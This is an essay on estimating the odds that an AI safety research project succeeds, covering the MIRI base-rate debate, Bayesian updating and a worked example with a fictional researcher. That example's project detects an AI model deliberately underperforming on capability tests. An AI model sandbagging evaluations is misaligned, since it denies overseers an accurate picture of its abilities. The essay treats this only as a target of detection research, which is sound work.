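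The AI Futures Project is a good example of a small group getting attention at the highest level of government. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the group's essay *AI 2027*, and that the group has since proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Vance reading the essay is better evidence of influence than most advocates can offer, but it doesn't show that he did anything differently.

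Wiener and Bores have the clearest individual roles because they sponsored the California and New York bills, which they could do because they were legislators. For an outside advocate, their record is better evidence of the value of finding a committed sponsor than of the odds of succeeding alone.

### When a success changes little

A law can pass and still have little effect. Officials may not enforce it, or a later government may undo it. In 1997 the US Interior Department pleased environmentalists by adopting a strict reading of an old mining law, which limited how much land a mine could use for processing ore. Baumgartner and colleagues report that George W. Bush's appointees rescinded the policy after he took office in 2001. Some laws also require what companies already do. The leading AI developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 made them mandatory, so its main effect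 on them may be to make the frameworks harder to abandon.

Delay can also reduce a law's value. Hashim and colleagues consider time the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double five times before those measures took effect.

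A major commitment by an AI company can have a much smaller effect than it appears to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. An advocate who had persuaded a leading laboratory to do this would have a strong claim to have changed its behaviour. But Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, reported that the project's model of AI progress predicts the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

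The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also comes from a model that depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up AI research, and it measures only the delay to capabilities. Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment work, which could reduce the danger even if capabilities arrived on almost the same date.

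The same model gives larger effects for a less dramatic measure, a waiting period before a company may use each new AI model to help develop the next. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if it kept this up while AI took over more of its research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months. An advocate who got a 14-day rule into law instead of a 90-day one could report the same formal success, but with perhaps a quarter of the delay. Some successes may even do harm. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that passing it as written would be worse than passing nothing because it would override so many state laws.

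## Can an unusual person set the base rate aside?

An applicant who has seen the figures for start-ups, grants and bills can object that the figures don't apply to them. Sometimes this is true, because a few people do have much better odds than most who try the same thing. People in AI safety have argued for more than a decade about how anyone could identify such people. One of the longest arguments was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organization that Yudkowsky co-founded.

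### The argument over MIRI's chances

In the 2013 LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success*, a user asked why MIRI's supporters gave it a "medium" chance of success, and what success meant. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, then the term for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. He would also be content if others reused MIRI's work, or if it was clear in hindsight that MIRI had mattered. Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, set a much stricter standard: MIRI had to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A medium chance of having mattered is far easier to believe than a medium chance of preventing such a catastrophe. One supporter gave MIRI about 10%, but another commenter noticed that this figure came from a forecast of whether humanity would survive the next hundred years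 or so.

Yudkowsky's main reason for hope was that almost nobody else was working on the problem, so a small group could make a difference. When pressed for a probability, he said he didn't know how to estimate "heroic probabilities". He argued that any rule for judging MIRI's goal impossible, if applied evenhandedly, would also have ruled out Google, Apple, and several lesser "impossibilities" he had already achieved. One of these was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very popular fan fiction that drew mathematics Olympiad medallists to MIRI.

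Shulman denied that a forecaster using statistics would have ruled out Google or Apple. The forecaster could start from the record of start-ups, then take into account what is known about founders with similar ability and experience, and the opinions of the best venture capitalists. He thought this would have given Apple a medium chance of doing fairly well and a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming enormous. Google's founders committed heavily only after they had an algorithm that was clearly worth money. According to another comment, someone who knew Mark Zuckerberg at college saw him, even before Facebook, as the most likely entrepreneur there because of his intelligence, ambition and earlier work in programming and business.

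Shulman also objected that Yudkowsky had picked Google and Apple as examples after they succeeded. He saw the same problem with Yudkowsky's own record, which included a programming language, a design for AI and a commercial software project that had all come to little. Shulman thought the whole record was good, but typical of people who had done extremely well on tests of verbal ability when young. He agreed that repeated successes show hidden ability and should raise a person's odds, but doubted they would raise them much for a task as hard as MIRI's.

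He found another warning sign in the estimate of MIRI's chance of averting a catastrophe. That chance depended on many separate questions, such as how hard AI is to build, how hard it is to make safe, how competent other researchers and governments are, and how productive a small team can be. Yudkowsky's answers nearly all implied a larger role for MIRI. Other people's answers were more mixed, as one would expect if the questions were largely independent. A funder can check whether an applicant's answers nearly all favour the applicant's own project.

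Yudkowsky asked Shulman to name the easiest achievement that would change his mind. This was fair, since anyone who calls an event nearly impossible should reconsider if it happens. Shulman answered that MIRI could make two advances in AI as important as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks, or that independent experts, without knowing who had produced what, could judge the output of MIRI's workshops many times better than that of equally qualified researchers. Yudkowsky rejected academics as judges because they would also dismiss ideas he thought were sound, such as freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them.

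Academics may well undervalue a new field, but a researcher who rejects outside judges has to offer donors some other test, because donors can't examine what is in the researcher's head. Wei Dai, another commenter, made this point about MIRI. A typical donor has no trustworthy inside view of the research and must rely on reference classes, even if the researcher doesn't have to.

Shulman thought MIRI had reduced the risk of catastrophe, though by less than ten percentage points. He also thought a charity could deserve funding with far less than a 10% chance of saving the world, so he was not arguing that MIRI should close.

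### How the examples turned out

Yudkowsky's cases included Quixey, a start-up that made a search engine for mobile apps. He had expected it to fail because he thought the idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, predicted that it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. By 2013 Quixey had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible. He considered the matter settled and concluded that Vassar could recognize exceptional people in advance.

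Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar praise a number of people and projects in this way, and that most had not done as well. Yudkowsky remembered only two such predictions. Their disagreement about Vassar's judgement was therefore largely about how many predictions to count. A single success would be impressive if Vassar had made two predictions, but could easily be luck if he had made twenty.

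Quixey raised more than $100 million but shut down in 2017, so Vassar was right if success meant attracting investors, and Yudkowsky's first guess was right if it meant building a lasting business. Either way, it was too early in 2013 to call the result final.

MIRI's own record is also mixed. It has not built a Friendly AI and no longer expects to. In 2013 it was turning from strategy to technical research, much of it mathematics that might help people design a safe AI from the ground up. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant thought the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower methods, which would look very different from such a design. The leading laboratories later relied on machine learning. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely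 failed. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would concentrate on policy and public communication instead.

It has done better by the looser standard of influence. Yudkowsky's writing brought many people into AI safety, and a book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, became a bestseller in 2025. But some of his influence may have increased the danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI and had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding. Wei Dai had warned of a different risk in 2013, that MIRI's own research might bring dangerous AI closer, but Yudkowsky was unconvinced.

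This history can't show who had the better estimate in 2013, because failure was 90% likely even if MIRI had a 10% chance of success, and only slightly more likely under Shulman's lower odds.

### Ten percent or one in a thousand?

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) restages the dispute as an imaginary conversation set in 2010, when Yudkowsky had just begun his Harry Potter story. A stranger from 2014 says the story will have more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on its site and will bring an Olympiad gold medallist to MIRI's workshops. The younger Yudkowsky puts the chance of a success at least that large at 10%. A sceptic called Pat Modesto considers 0.1% generous.

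Pat works from the number of competitors:

1. There are about 500,000 stories, of which 90% are bad. That leaves 50,000.
2. Of those, 90% are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals.
3. Yudkowsky writes well enough to be in the top tenth of these, so he has a 1 in 500 chance of being the best.
4. Other sites have fewer stories but better ones, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,000.

The younger Yudkowsky arrives at 10% by imagining bets. He would gladly bet $1 to win $20 if the story succeeds, but would start to feel nervous betting $1 to win only $4. He takes roughly the geometric mean of the two, √(20 × 4) ≈ 9, which gives odds of 9 to 1 against, or 10%. He can't explain the estimate any further because it depends on a book that so far exists only in his head. Pat replies that it should be possible to communicate valid evidence, and that people with worthless theories of physics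 also report a certainty they can't explain.

Yudkowsky objects to the outside view because a critic can use it to make any project look hopeless by "cherry-picking a reference class that predicts failure". Maude, a bystander who joins the conversation later, does this. Pat thinks it would be easier to contribute to AI alignment than to write the leading Harry Potter story, because hardly anyone works on alignment. Maude counts everyone in machine learning, machine ethics and the economics of automation as a competitor, and concludes the opposite. Yudkowsky suggests that such critics are really defending a ranking of people, and that they want to see a "hero license", meaning proof that a person already has enough standing to attempt something the critics admire.

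Pat and Maude both seem to choose whichever reference class makes the achievement they respect look hardest. But an applicant can cheat in the same way by choosing a flattering class, such as people with unusually high test scores. Both sides can reduce the problem by choosing several classes before looking up how often their members succeeded.

Another weakness of Pat's calculation is that it treats the 500 best writers as interchangeable, although anyone can read their stories. Yudkowsky had read the most highly regarded stories and thought he could see what was missing. If he judged them correctly, he learns little more from the number of other writers. A safety researcher who has studied every published attempt at a problem can make the same argument if they can say what those attempts missed.

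Pat also breaks the project into steps and multiplies their probabilities (80%, 50%, 25% and 50%) to get 5%. Yudkowsky objects that a critic can push any estimate down by listing more steps, that the steps affect one another, and that people can repair a failure or work around it. The four levels of success described earlier avoid part of this problem, because each percentage assumes that the project has reached the level above. The result would still be too low if someone set each percentage low out of caution.

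The story's success does not prove that 10% was the better estimate. It would have favoured 10% over 0.1% by a factor of a hundred if both forecasts had been on record in 2010, but Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, and the 10% is what he then believed his younger self would have said. When he raised the same example in 2013, Shulman asked when he had predicted it, and recalled hearing such claims only once the story was clearly popular. Yudkowsky also chose this project from several, and he would be unlikely to have written the dialogue if it had failed. If a hundred people each have a 0.1% chance, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one succeeds and can tell a similar story.

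Readers of *Hero Licensing* raised further objections. One pointed out that nothing in it shows that Pat is badly calibrated. Another thought Pat had overlooked the best evidence available, which was that Yudkowsky had already started writing and the work was going well.

### When to trust one's own judgement

*Hero Licensing* is a supplement to Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which argues against what he calls modest epistemology. Modest people distrust any belief that they can do something unusually well, because they may be deluding themselves. The argument for modesty is stronger than Pat makes it look. When two people disagree, each thinks the other is wrong, so the disagreement alone gives neither a reason to think they are more reliable. Confidence in one's own ability is also only weak evidence of skill. In the best-known study of this, people who scored in the bottom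 half of a test thought on average that they had beaten about 60% of the others, and people in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%.

Modesty in this sense means starting from the record of similar attempts and departing from it only for reasons that would also persuade an informed stranger. A researcher can do this and still take on an ambitious project.

Yudkowsky's alternative is to ask how hard other people have been trying, and what they would gain by succeeding. Nobody should expect to outguess the price of Microsoft shares, because thousands of skilled people would profit from correcting a mistake. The governors of the Bank of Japan earn no bonus when the economy grows, so Yudkowsky found it plausible that their monetary policy was wrong and that an outsider could tell. He also describes his wife's severe winter depression, which ordinary light boxes had not relieved. He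 found no study of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 on materials and hung 130 bulbs in their home. Her symptoms largely went away. One patient can't show that the treatment works in general, but it cost little to find out whether it would help her.

Aaronson's *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* summarizes the book's advice that going against the experts usually fails when many people are competing for the same money or fame, and is more promising where bad incentives keep experts from acting on what they know. By that test, fan fiction was a poor place to expect an easy win, and AI alignment in 2010 was a good one. Alignment fits the test less well now, because the field has large funders and the laboratories have their own safety teams. An applicant who claims an idea is untried should first check whether people have tried it and dropped it. The argument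 for going against the experts still works for problems that the funders and laboratories have some reason to avoid.

Critics questioned the book's evidence. Yudkowsky himself calls the Bank of Japan a "cherry-picked example", and readers pointed out that it proves little, because Nobel laureates had criticized the bank too and a modest person who followed the best economists could have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion. Another reader doubted that the bank had done so badly. From 1992 to 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and Japanese unemployment never rose above 5.6%.

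A fair test would count every time Yudkowsky disagreed with the experts. He admits in the book that he wrongly endorsed a theory about the causes of obesity and lost a bet on the pace of progress in AI. One critic proposed that he show his arguments to a random sample of experts and see whether they changed their minds. The critic recalled that the philosopher David Chalmers had once sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory to half a dozen leading specialists, none of whom were impressed. A defender of the book replied that experts' opinions should carry weight only in fields that reward them for being right. That is reasonable, but someone has to judge which fields those are, and an applicant has a stake in the answer. A commenter on Aaronson's review similarly complained that Yudkowsky looks for bad incentives in everyone except himself.

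### What it takes to get from 0.1% to 10%

A forecaster can use both the base rate and the evidence about a particular person. Bayes' rule combines them using odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the project will succeed than if it will fail. Pat's 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and Yudkowsky's 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To get from one to the other, the likelihood ratio has to be

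(1/9) ÷ (1/999) = 111.

Few kinds of evidence are that strong. If something is true of a third of the projects that fail, its likelihood ratio can't exceed 3, even if it is true of every project that succeeds. To reach 111 alone, it would have to be true of at most one failed project in 111. Feeling certain is much weaker evidence than that, since a third of the business owners in the 1985 survey were certain of success. Yudkowsky quotes a letter in which the economist John Maynard Keynes was "quite sure" that his next book would transform economics. It did, but nobody has collected letters from authors who were just as sure about now-forgotten books.

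#### Past results

A past success can be much stronger evidence if the task was similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the people who attempt very hard projects are exceptional and have a 10% chance of success each time, while everyone else has a 0.01% chance. If someone succeeds at their first attempt, the chance that they are exceptional rises from 1% to 91%, which raises their odds for the next project.

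| Next project | Chance before the first success | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard, needs the same ability | 0.11% | 9.1% |
| A hundred times harder, needs the same ability | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| Equally hard, needs an unrelated ability | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The first row supports Yudkowsky, because a single success raises an unknown person's chance from about Pat's figure to 9.1%. If the person had also failed five times, the chance would still be 8.6%, since even exceptional people fail at nine out of ten such projects. The second row supports Shulman, because the success multiplies the chance by the same factor of about 83 but leaves it below 1 in 1,000. The story's success should raise MIRI's chance by a smaller factor than that, because MIRI's goal was far harder than writing a popular story and needed partly different abilities.

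Real track records have been much weaker evidence than in this example. Venture-backed founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 20% for first-time founders. That is a likelihood ratio of

(0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.20/0.80) ≈ 1.7.

This is partly because investors had already screened both groups, which removed some of the difference between them. A previous success may be more informative to a funder whose applicants nobody has screened.

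#### Expert judgement

The blind comparison that Shulman proposed for MIRI's workshops would prevent judges from rewarding a famous name. How strong the resulting evidence is depends on how well judges can predict success. At MATS, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Suppose judges predict the value of research about as well as that, their scores and the true values both follow a bell curve, and success means being in the top 0.1%. An applicant at the 99th percentile of the judges' scores would then have between a 0.6% and a 1.6% chance of success. That is a likelihood ratio between about 6 and 17, which is useful but well below 111. Research on a new problem may be even harder to judge than a fellowship application.

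#### Early working results

An early result can be strong evidence if most failing projects never get one. A method that already works on a small model is more promising than a plan to develop one, and a stranger can check it, unlike a feeling of certainty. But the result has to be relevant to the level of success being estimated. Coordinal's test scores were evidence that its founders could build the system, but not that anyone would use it.

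#### Combining the evidence

Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a ratio of 111. The figures in this table are invented.

| Evidence | If the project will succeed | If it will fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant has solved a similar problem | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Blind reviewers rank the proposal in the top tenth | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| The method already works in a small test | 75% | 20% | 3.75 |
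| All three | – | – | 112.5 |

All three pieces of evidence together raise the chance from 0.1% to about 10%. Multiplying their ratios is valid only if each piece adds something the others don't. If the reviewers ranked the proposal highly *because* of the small test and the earlier solution, their opinion adds nothing, so the combined ratio falls to 5 × 3.75, or about 19, and the chance to 1.8%. Applicants often make this mistake by listing a prize, a prestigious fellowship and a letter of recommendation as separate evidence when all three rest on the same paper.

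The calculation also has to start from the right base rate. If the 0.1% is already the success rate for people who have solved a similar problem, counting the earlier solution again would make the estimate too high.

### Goals that nobody has reached

Some applicants raise the more basic objection that no reference class fits a goal nobody has reached. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in 2024 about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases similar to extinction by AI, and no well-tested theory from which to calculate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that these estimates are guesses that look more precise than they are, and are therefore too unreliable to guide policy.

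The objection is much weaker for a project's earlier levels of success. Many people have finished papers, persuaded others to use a new method, or tried to change what a powerful organization does. None of these classes matches an alignment project exactly, but several together can still show which estimates are hard to defend. Suppose that a researcher gives a new method a 60% chance of changing how a leading laboratory trains its models. Three imperfect comparisons are available:

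- Of the venture investments made between 2004 and 2013, about 4% returned at least ten times the money and 0.4% returned at least fifty times.
- Manifund's regrantors have supported 201 projects, and one of them may account for most of the measured value.
- In Washington, a typical side seeking a policy change had a 24% chance of getting at least part of it within two years, or 6% if the administration was against it.

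These rates run from about 0.4% to 24%, all below 60%. Starting from 4%, the researcher would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36 to justify 60%. The true chance could still lie outside the range. All three comparisons cover projects that already had investors, a grant or a professional lobbyist, so they are more likely to overstate a beginner's chance than understate it.

Reference classes based on the person can also lead to very different estimates from those based on the problem. In the 2013 thread, Shulman compared Yudkowsky with other highly gifted students, many of whom go on to do well. Wei Dai compared him with philosophers who believe they have solved a philosophical problem, nearly all of whom are wrong or have only part of the answer. The first comparison is a reason to expect Yudkowsky to achieve something notable, and the second is a reason to doubt that it would be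 a complete solution to Friendly AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is hard to answer when a project aims to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, because no set of comparisons will show how likely it is to succeed. Yudkowsky suggested in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success* that donors could do without absolute numbers and ask only which project was more likely to lead to a good outcome. This can work for choosing between two similar projects, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to fund either of them now or save the money. Another comment in the thread illustrates this with the question of whether someone in 1960 should have preferred ten clever people working on safe AI for the next twenty years, or a billion dollars and a large movement starting in 1990.

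## How can a researcher arrive at a number?

A researcher who accepts that base rates matter still has to turn them into a figure for one project. A sensible way is to make one estimate from past cases and another from the plan, then look for mistakes where the two disagree:

1. Fix the level of success and a date.
2. Look up the base rate in two or three reference classes.
3. Adjust it for evidence about the person and the plan.
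4. Separately, break the project into stages, multiply their chances, and compare the two results.
5. Ask informed outsiders for their own numbers before showing them the result.
6. Give a best estimate and a range.

Maya, a fictional researcher, plans to spend 2027 working alone on a method for detecting when an AI model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The figures for her project are also fictional.

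### A question and three base rates

Maya wants other people to use the method, which is the second level of success described earlier. She writes down the question: "By 31 December 2028, will at least two groups with no tie to me have published results that use this method?" A citation alone won't count, but rebuilding the method from her paper will. A colleague agrees to decide borderline cases so Maya can't relax the rule if things go badly.

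She then picks three reference classes before looking up any results, and counts how many cases in each reached the same level within two years.

| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year grants to individuals for a safety method | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Published papers on detecting bad behaviour in AI models | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| First solo projects by graduates of Maya's training programme | 25 | 1 | 4% |

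The papers are all finished work, but only about 60% of solo projects comparable to Maya's finish in time, so she lowers the 25% to 15%. The average of 10%, 15% and 4% is just under 10%, and she rounds it up to 10%. More elaborate weighting would add little because the samples are so small. With one success in 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

### Evidence about Maya and her plan

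Next, Maya estimates a likelihood ratio for each relevant fact about her project.

| Evidence | Projects that succeed | Projects that fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method already works on a small model | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Strangers already use software the researcher wrote | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |
| A laboratory team is working on the same problem | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The ratios multiply to 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, or about 14%.

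If Maya had left out the laboratory team, she would have got 25%. People remember their own strengths more easily than they remember their rivals, so it helps to have someone else supply the unfavourable evidence. The percentages are also guesses, and Maya should distrust any ratio far from 1 that she couldn't justify to a stranger.

### Two ways to get the stages wrong

Maya gets the other estimate from her plan by listing the stages her project has to pass and multiplying the chances of passing each one. This guards against the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

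Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the conjunction fallacy with professional forecasters in 1982, as they reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and the typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The forecasters rated the scenario with the extra condition more than three times as likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

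A good proposal can have the same effect on its reader. "A laboratory's safety team will try the method on its next model and publish what it finds" sounds more plausible than "a laboratory will publish a result", even though the first is only one way the second could happen.

Multiplication can also make the estimate far too low. Six stages with an 80% chance each give 0.8⁶, or 26%, but that estimate is right only if passing one stage doesn't change the chance of passing the next and the project can't succeed without passing all six.

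| Assumption about six stages at 80% each | Chance of getting through all six |
|---|---|
| Independent stages | 26% |
| Half of projects have a 95% chance at every stage, half have 65% | 41% |
| Independent stages, but half of all failures can be bypassed | 53% |
| One hidden cause decides every stage | 80% |

The 41% is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶. Most weak projects fail before the sixth stage, so the projects that reach it are mostly strong, and on average they have a 91% chance of passing it. Someone who estimates 80% for that stage has forgotten that the project must already have passed the other five.

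Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Trump won, though that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky noticed that people overlook links between stages and ways around them, and also hesitate to give any stage 95% or more even when it deserves it.

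Listing the stages is still worthwhile, since an applicant who refuses to list them can hide a weak one. Maya can avoid most of the bias by estimating the chance of passing each stage assuming the project has passed every earlier one, and then adding the chance of success by other routes.

### Imagining the failure

Maya can only multiply the probabilities of stages she has thought of. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem as a way of finding others. Before a project starts, the people involved imagine that it has already failed and write down why. In a team, this makes it easier for people to voice their doubts. Someone working alone loses that benefit unless they invite a few colleagues.

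The evidence for premortems is limited. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cited a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, but they studied the explanations people gave without testing whether they were correct. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) later had 178 people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence more than criticizing the plan or listing pros and cons did, but nobody could tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

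A premortem will probably lower a researcher's confidence even if the plan is good, because people give more weight to a possibility when someone spells out its parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. A premortem is therefore better for finding missing stages and repairing the plan than for deciding how far to lower the estimate.

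Maya imagines that it is January 2029 and nobody has used her method. She thinks of three explanations: it worked only on small models, the code was too hard to install, or an AI company released a similar tool first. She can fix the code by having a few strangers test it. Her list of stages left out the risk that a company releases a similar tool first, so she adds it.

### What AI agents do to the odds

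AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, increasingly affect the chance that someone else finishes first. They also make it more likely that Maya finishes at all.

Kinniment and colleagues measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, and report that public models are improving rapidly on test tasks relevant to AI research. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the growth rate hardly changed under different assumptions. The lengths themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

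Agents do less well on the messier work of a real laboratory. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement may partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's figures with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, Naam calculated that the benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times too long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra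 at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

Maya doesn't need agents to succeed unaided, though, because she can step in when one gets stuck. In OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one intervention from a human researcher. People also still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

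A person working alone can add most to research through judgement, but that advantage is shrinking. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a similar change at OpenAI. When the company's researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said its coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

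Maya's competitors have the same agents and can afford to run more of them. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $43,000 would have lasted 18 working days. OpenAI is also putting more effort into Maya's field. By its own rough count, contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September.

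A project of mostly routine experiments with a clear score is therefore the easiest for a laboratory to duplicate. Maya's odds are better if success depends on an unusual question, or on work a company would rather not do, such as testing its own claims. She also has to leave time to check her results. In October, OpenAI published a large set of AI-produced mathematical results. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

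Without agents, Maya would have given herself a 50% chance of releasing a working method on time and an 85% chance of being first if she did. If everyone has agents, she puts these at 70% and 60%. Each pair multiplies to about 42%, so in this example the agents make her much more productive without improving her odds. They would improve her odds more on a project that nobody else wants to do.

### Comparing the two estimates

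Maya can now fill in her stages.

| Stage | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on large models | 50% | 50% |
| Maya releases it by March 2028 | 70% | 35% |
| Nobody has released a comparable tool by then | 60% | 21% |
| Two outside groups publish results with it by December 2028 | 30% | 6.3% |

The table covers only one route to success. If someone else releases a tool first, Maya thinks there is still a 15% chance that two groups will use hers as well, perhaps to check one tool against the other. This adds 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.15, or 2.1%. If the method works but she releases the tool late, she gives it a 10% chance, which adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%. These bring the total to 9.9%.

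The stages therefore give about 10%, and the adjusted base rate was 14%. These are close enough, given how much guesswork went into both, so Maya settles on 12%. If the stages had given 1%, she would have looked for a stage she had counted twice or a route she had missed. If they had given 60%, she would most likely have been describing the plan as she hoped it would go.

### Can outsiders predict research results?

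Maya asks four people who know the field for their estimates and doesn't tell them hers until they have answered, because people's guesses drift towards any number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

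Combining several people's judgements is often more accurate than relying on any one of them, according to research reviewed in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Some forecasters also "extremize" the average by moving it further from 50%, reasoning that each person has only part of the information. There is little reason to do this with four people who have all read the same proposal.

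Individual experts, however, are bad at guessing which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from AI papers, hid the results, and asked which method in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. For 45 pairs about language models, they recruited five researchers for each of five topics and used each group's majority view. They also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers.

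| Who predicted | Correct, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Specially trained language model | 64.4% |

The experts did no better than chance. The best experts' 60% is inflated, because Wen and colleagues identified them by their scores on these same pairs. Each expert sided with the majority about 75% of the time, so agreement among Maya's four outsiders would not show that they were right. However, the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and the gap between the majority and the trained model was only seven pairs.

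The trained model got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas it could not have read about. General-purpose models without the training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model, which got 77.1% right after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its reasoning scored 71.35%. Mule and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal results, which made the task easier. Neither team tested the much stronger models released since, which may need less training.

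These systems could help Maya estimate one stage, whether her method will beat the standard one. If she gives it an even chance and a system that is right 77% of the time favours it, her estimate should rise to about 77%. With 63.6% accuracy, which is probably more realistic for a new idea, it should rise only to about 64%. But neither study tested whether anyone would use the winning method, and most of Maya's uncertainty is about that.

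Outsiders can tell Maya more about whether her work would be used than about what results it would get. A researcher at a laboratory may know that a team there has already built something similar, and the head of a small group can say whether the group would try the method. Maya's four outsiders answer 3%, 5%, 8% and 12%. She averages their estimates with her own, weighting all five equally, and gets 8%. She then asks the person who said 3% why, since that person may know a fact the others don't.

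She reports "about 8%, and probably between 3% and 15%". For a single decision the 8% is enough, because it already accounts for her uncertainty. The range shows the funder how far reasonable people disagree and how much another week of research might change the estimate. An estimate of 8% based on hundreds of similar projects would have a much narrower range.

### Learning from one's own record

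Even a careful researcher will learn slowly from the final outcomes of ambitious projects. If each project has a 10% chance of success, the chance of ten failures in a row is 35%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 82%, only 2.3 times as high. A researcher who began by thinking 10% and 2% equally likely, and who finished one project a year, would be only 70% sure that 2% was right after ten years of failures.

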